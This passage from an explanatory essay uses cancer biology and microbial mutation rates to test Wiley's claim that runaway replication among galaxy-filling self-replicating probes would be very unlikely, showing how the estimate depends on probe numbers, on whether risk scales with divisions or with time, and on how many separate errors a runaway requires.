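Wiley uses human cancer, in which a cell starts to multiply without limit, to estimate how likely the same failure would be among probes. A human body goes through about 10<sup>16</sup> cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many as the 10<sup>11</sup> copies needed to put one probe at every star in the Galaxy. Wiley concludes that the mission's risk of a "cancer" should be about 1/100,000 of one person's lifetime risk, even before engineers do anything to lower it.

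### Checking the numbers

The estimated number of divisions is well supported. *The distribution of cellular turnover in the human body* (Sender and Milo, 2021) estimates that a body replaces about 330 billion cells a day. Over 80 years that comes to 9.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> cells, and replacing each one takes about one division. Growing the body adds very few divisions, since it contains only about 30 trillion cells (University of Virginia School of Medicine, *The Distribution of Cellular Turnover in the Human Body*, 2021).

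Wiley gives no figure for a person's risk of cancer. The American Cancer Society's *Lifetime Probability of Developing (2019, 2021-2022) or Dying (2021-2023) from Cancer, US* (2026) puts the lifetime risk of developing it at 39.2% for men and 38.7% for women, excluding the common skin cancers. A risk of about 0.4 spread over 10<sup>16</sup> cell divisions is 4 × 10<sup>−17</sup> per division. If each copying event carried the same risk, the expected number of runaway lines would be as follows.

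| Scenario | N | Expected runaway lines |
|---|---|---|
| One probe per star in the Galaxy | 10<sup>11</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| The same, with 1,000 spares for each star | 10<sup>14</sup> | 0.004 |
| A million replicators in every system in the Galaxy | 10<sup>17</sup> | 4 |
| One probe per star in the Galaxy, rebuilt every 1,000 years for 10 billion years | 10<sup>18</sup> | 40 |
| One probe per star in the reachable universe | 10<sup>21</sup> | 40,000 |

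Wiley's reassuring conclusion therefore depends on counting one probe per star and stopping at the edge of the Galaxy. The expected number reaches one at 2.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> copies, which probes would pass if they built a million replicators in each system. Expanding to every reachable star would make 100,000 times as many copies as a body makes cells, and at that scale the same argument becomes alarming. Counting only fatal cancers, which kill about 17% of people, would lower the expected numbers by a little more than half.

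### Which cells can start a cancer

The calculation also assumes that every division is equally dangerous, which is far from true in a body. According to *The “telomereless” erythrocytes and telomere‐length dependent erythropoiesis*, red blood cells account for 65% of daily cell turnover and neutrophils, a short-lived type of white blood cell, for another 18%. A mature red blood cell has no nucleus and never divides, so it cannot pass a mutation on. *Can Peto’s paradox be used as the null hypothesis* says that many cancers, perhaps most, may start in stem cells, the rare cells that renew themselves and supply the other cells.

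A probe is more like a stem cell than a red blood cell, because its descendants inherit its blueprint. According to *Solutions to Peto's paradox revealed by mathematical modelling* (Caulin, Graham and colleagues, 2015), the colon has about 120 million stem cells, each dividing every four days. Together they divide about 9 × 10<sup>11</sup> times in 80 years. The lifetime risk of colorectal cancer is about 3.9%, so the risk per stem cell division is about 4 × 10<sup>−14</sup>, a thousand times the average for all cells. At that rate, filling the Galaxy has about a 1 in 250 chance of producing a runaway line, instead of 1 in 250,000. Caulin and colleagues took the division rate from an earlier model and note that researchers are still investigating it.

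Cell divisions may be the wrong thing to count. In *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues (2026) point to recent evidence that most mutations start with DNA damage and can arise without cell division. Neurons, which no longer divide, accumulate mutations about ten times as fast as the cell line that produces sperm.

If the risk depends on time, 30 trillion cells living for 80 years give 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> cell-years, and the risk is about 1.7 × 10<sup>−16</sup> per cell-year. One probe at each of 10<sup>11</sup> stars for a million years gives 10<sup>17</sup> probe-years, and about 17 runaway lines would be expected. The same cancer risk can therefore make a Galaxy-wide mission look either very safe or almost certain to go wrong, depending on whether the risk is assumed to depend on time.

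### Bigger animals

Comparing species gives a more direct test of whether each cell carries the same risk. In 1977 the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that people have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long. Yet people do not have many orders of magnitude more cancer, as Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) write in *Paradoxical indeed*. Biologists call this Peto's paradox.

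Simons (2025), in *Peto’s paradox’s relevance is off the scale*, shows how steeply cancer should increase if the risk per cell were constant. With C cells that each have a probability p of becoming malignant, the chance of cancer is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>C</sup>

An animal's chance of getting cancer has the same form as the chance of at least one copying error among N copies. If p, the chance that any one cell becomes cancerous, is one in a million, about 1% of animals with 10,000 cells would get cancer, compared with about 95% of animals with three million.

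Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, analysed 263 species and found that larger ones get more cancer. Simons replies that the increase is far smaller than predicted. In Butler and colleagues' data, the cancer rate rises from about 2.5% to about 7% as body mass increases roughly 3,000-fold, while a constant risk per cell would make cancer practically certain in the larger animals.

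The disagreement is mostly about how to define the paradox. Butler and colleagues take it to mean that body size makes no difference to cancer risk, while their critics take it to mean that size makes much less difference than it should. Both sides think that large animals have evolved better defences against cancer.

If the risk per division varies so much between species, a figure measured in people cannot be assumed to apply to probes, which weakens Wiley's argument. Wiley expects engineers to do at least as well as evolution, but evolution acted on a great many animals, and those with weak defences tended to leave fewer offspring. Engineers can test copies of a blueprint in advance, but they cannot run thousands of galaxy-wide expansions and keep the designs that survive.

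### Why a tumour needs several mutations

In the first of Caulin and colleagues' two models, a cell becomes cancerous when it has accumulated k particular mutations. If each mutation has probability u of occurring per division, the chance that a given line of cells has all k after d divisions is about (ud)<sup>k</sup>. For the human colon, they use k = 6 and u = 3 × 10<sup>−6</sup>. After 90 years, d is about 8,200, so (ud)<sup>6</sup> is about 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. With 120 million stem cells, the lifetime risk in this model is about 2.5%.

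A blue whale with the same parameters and 1,000 times as many cells would be certain to have colorectal cancer by the age of 80. But the risk depends on the sixth power of the mutation rate, u, so a rate only 3.2 times lower would cancel the difference (3.2<sup>6</sup> ≈ 1,000). Requiring two more mutations would do the same. In the second model, where lines of cells can die out, it would take a mutation rate only 2.3 times lower or one more required mutation.

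Builders could also design probes so that a line runs away only after several separate errors. An expansion to every reachable star makes 100,000 times as many copies as a body does. If a runaway line needed six errors, an error rate seven times lower would offset the extra copies. If it needed only one, the rate would have to be 100,000 times lower. One error is enough when a probe relies on a single instruction to stop replicating, so the body's record is very little evidence about the safety of such a probe.

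Driver mutations, which give a cell an advantage over its neighbours and help to cause cancer, are common in the body. *On measuring selection in cancer from subclonal mutation frequencies* uses an estimate of about 10<sup>−5</sup> driver mutations per cell division, which is 250 billion times the cancer risk of 4 × 10<sup>−17</sup> per division. If probes made such errors at the same rate and a single error were enough to start a runaway line, filling the Galaxy would produce about a million runaway lines.

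So accurate copying is only part of the body's protection against cancer. Most cancers need several mutations, and the body also removes many mutated cells. de Manuel and colleagues add that the structure of some tissues makes it harder for a line of mutant cells to spread.

### Selection without cancer

Cancer risk is also a poor measure of how often variants spread. *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale* (Lawson, Abascal and colleagues, 2025) reports about 62,000 driver mutations in cells from the cheek linings of 1,042 volunteers. In older people, 10% to 20% of these cells carried a driver mutation, yet the lifetime risk of cancer of the mouth or throat is only 1.6% for men and 0.7% for women.

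Many of these variants seem to be harmless. About 10% of cheek cells in people aged 65 to 85 had driver mutations in the gene NOTCH1, which is mutated in 16% of head and neck cancers. Lawson and colleagues infer from these similar figures that cells with NOTCH1 mutations spread without being more likely than their neighbours to become cancerous. Mutations in TP53 look more dangerous, since they occur in about 3% of the cheek cells but 69% of the cancers.

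Cancer comes at the end of a longer process. Martincorena, Raine and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Patterns of Selection in Cancer and Somatic Tissues*, examined 7,664 tumours and found that each carried, on average, about four mutations favoured by selection. In the terms used for probes, a typical tumour is already a case of cumulative selection, while the cheek lining of an older person is full of viable variants that have spread only a little. Wiley's comparison counts only the tumours, but the runaway that Sagan and Newman feared might need just one heritable change. The number of tumours could therefore greatly understate how often a similar runaway would occur.

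Another difference is that a tumour normally dies with its host, after a few decades at most, while a line of mutant probes has no host and could last for billions of years. But a tumour gets everything it needs to grow from its host's blood, whereas a mutant probe would have to mine its own metal and cross light-years to reach more. The figures of 4 × 10<sup>−6</sup> and 40,000 runaway lines are therefore illustrations of how much depends on N, not forecasts.

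### All the cells that have ever lived

Life on Earth is a much larger replicating population than a human body, and it has evolved. *More than duodecillion cells have existed on Earth in its history* (Live Science) estimates that about 10<sup>30</sup> cells are alive today and that between 10<sup>39</sup> and 10<sup>40</sup> have ever existed. The historical total comes from the amount of organic matter that living things have produced, using the present ratio of production to cells. Nearly all of the cells were single-celled microbes.

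Drake (2009), in *Avoiding Dangerous Missense*, compared mutation rates in viruses, bacteria and fungi. Their genomes differ in length by a factor of about 6,000, but most of them have between 0.003 and 0.004 mutations each time the genome is copied. For the bacterium *E. coli* the figure is 0.0037. If that is typical, the expected number of mutations in the history of life is

λ ≈ 10<sup>39</sup> × 0.0037 ≈ 4 × 10<sup>36</sup>

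or ten times as many with the higher estimate of the number of cells.

With numbers this large, even very rare combinations of mutations become likely. *E. coli* makes any particular substitution of one DNA letter for another about once in four billion copies. If all cells had mutated like *E. coli*, each possible substitution would have occurred more than 10<sup>29</sup> times, and four particular substitutions would have occurred together in the same copying event about five times.

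An expansion of 10<sup>11</sup> probes is tiny by comparison. About fifteen of the largest bacterial populations that Fusco and colleagues grew would together contain as many cells. Probes that copied their blueprints as accurately as bacteria copy DNA would make about 400 million errors while filling the Galaxy. That is plenty for variants to arise, but about 10<sup>28</sup> times fewer errors than life has had.

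The comparison is uninformative for probes with good error correction. In the earlier example, a blueprint protected by voting among seven stored versions had a μ of 3.5 × 10<sup>−47</sup>, assuming independent faults. If probes copied it as many times as there have ever been cells on Earth, the chance of any error would be about one in three million.

Microbes offer no example of a population like that. A single replication of *E. coli* has a λ of 0.0037, and a colony growing from one cell reaches a λ of about one after eight doublings. In predicting that machines will mutate as life does, Benford extrapolates from populations with many errors to one that may have none. Biologists also couldn't expect to find a counterexample among their own ancestors, since complex organisms exist only because earlier ones mutated.

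### What biology can calibrate

Biological mutation rates probably don't mark the best accuracy that any copying system could achieve, though they would still be useful if they did. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection tends to favour more accurate copying, and biologists disagree about what stops it from raising accuracy further.

One explanation is that each further improvement in accuracy burdens the organism more than it helps. Drake found support for this in two microbes that live at about 75 °C, where mutations tend to do more damage. Their mutation rates are about one-fifth those of microbes at ordinary temperatures, as one would expect if selection favored greater accuracy when its benefits outweighed the burden.

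Another explanation, the drift barrier, is that the benefit of a small improvement in copying accuracy eventually becomes too slight for selection to outweigh chance. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* estimates that yeast's mutation rate is more than 3,000 times the lowest rate this barrier would allow, which suggests that drift does not limit yeast's accuracy. Under either explanation, cells could be more accurate than they are. Builders can choose a probe's accuracy directly, so biology cannot supply a value of μ for probes.

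The comparison also cannot supply v, the share of errors that leave a working probe. Lawson and colleagues found little sign that selection removes most mutations in the protein-coding parts of genes, so v for body cells is probably close to one. But body cells have two copies of most genes and neighbours that support them, and a probe may have neither.

Cells provide good evidence about how checks combine. When *E. coli* copies its DNA, the copying enzyme inserts a wrong letter about once in every 110,000 letters. Proofreading misses about 1.7% of these mistakes, and a separate repair system misses about 0.5% of the rest. Multiplying these three rates gives about 8 × 10<sup>−10</sup> errors per letter, so the two checks together reduce the error rate more than 10,000-fold.

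A lineage of cells can also lose one of its error checks and survive. *Oenococcus oeni*, a bacterium used in winemaking, lacks the usual repair system. It and its relative *Oenococcus kitaharae* appear to mutate unusually fast. Drake notes that this condition would normally be very harmful, and that nobody knows whether losing the repair system helped these bacteria or whether they have been unable to get it back. In either case, they are a precedent for a line of probes that loses its error checking and keeps replicating.
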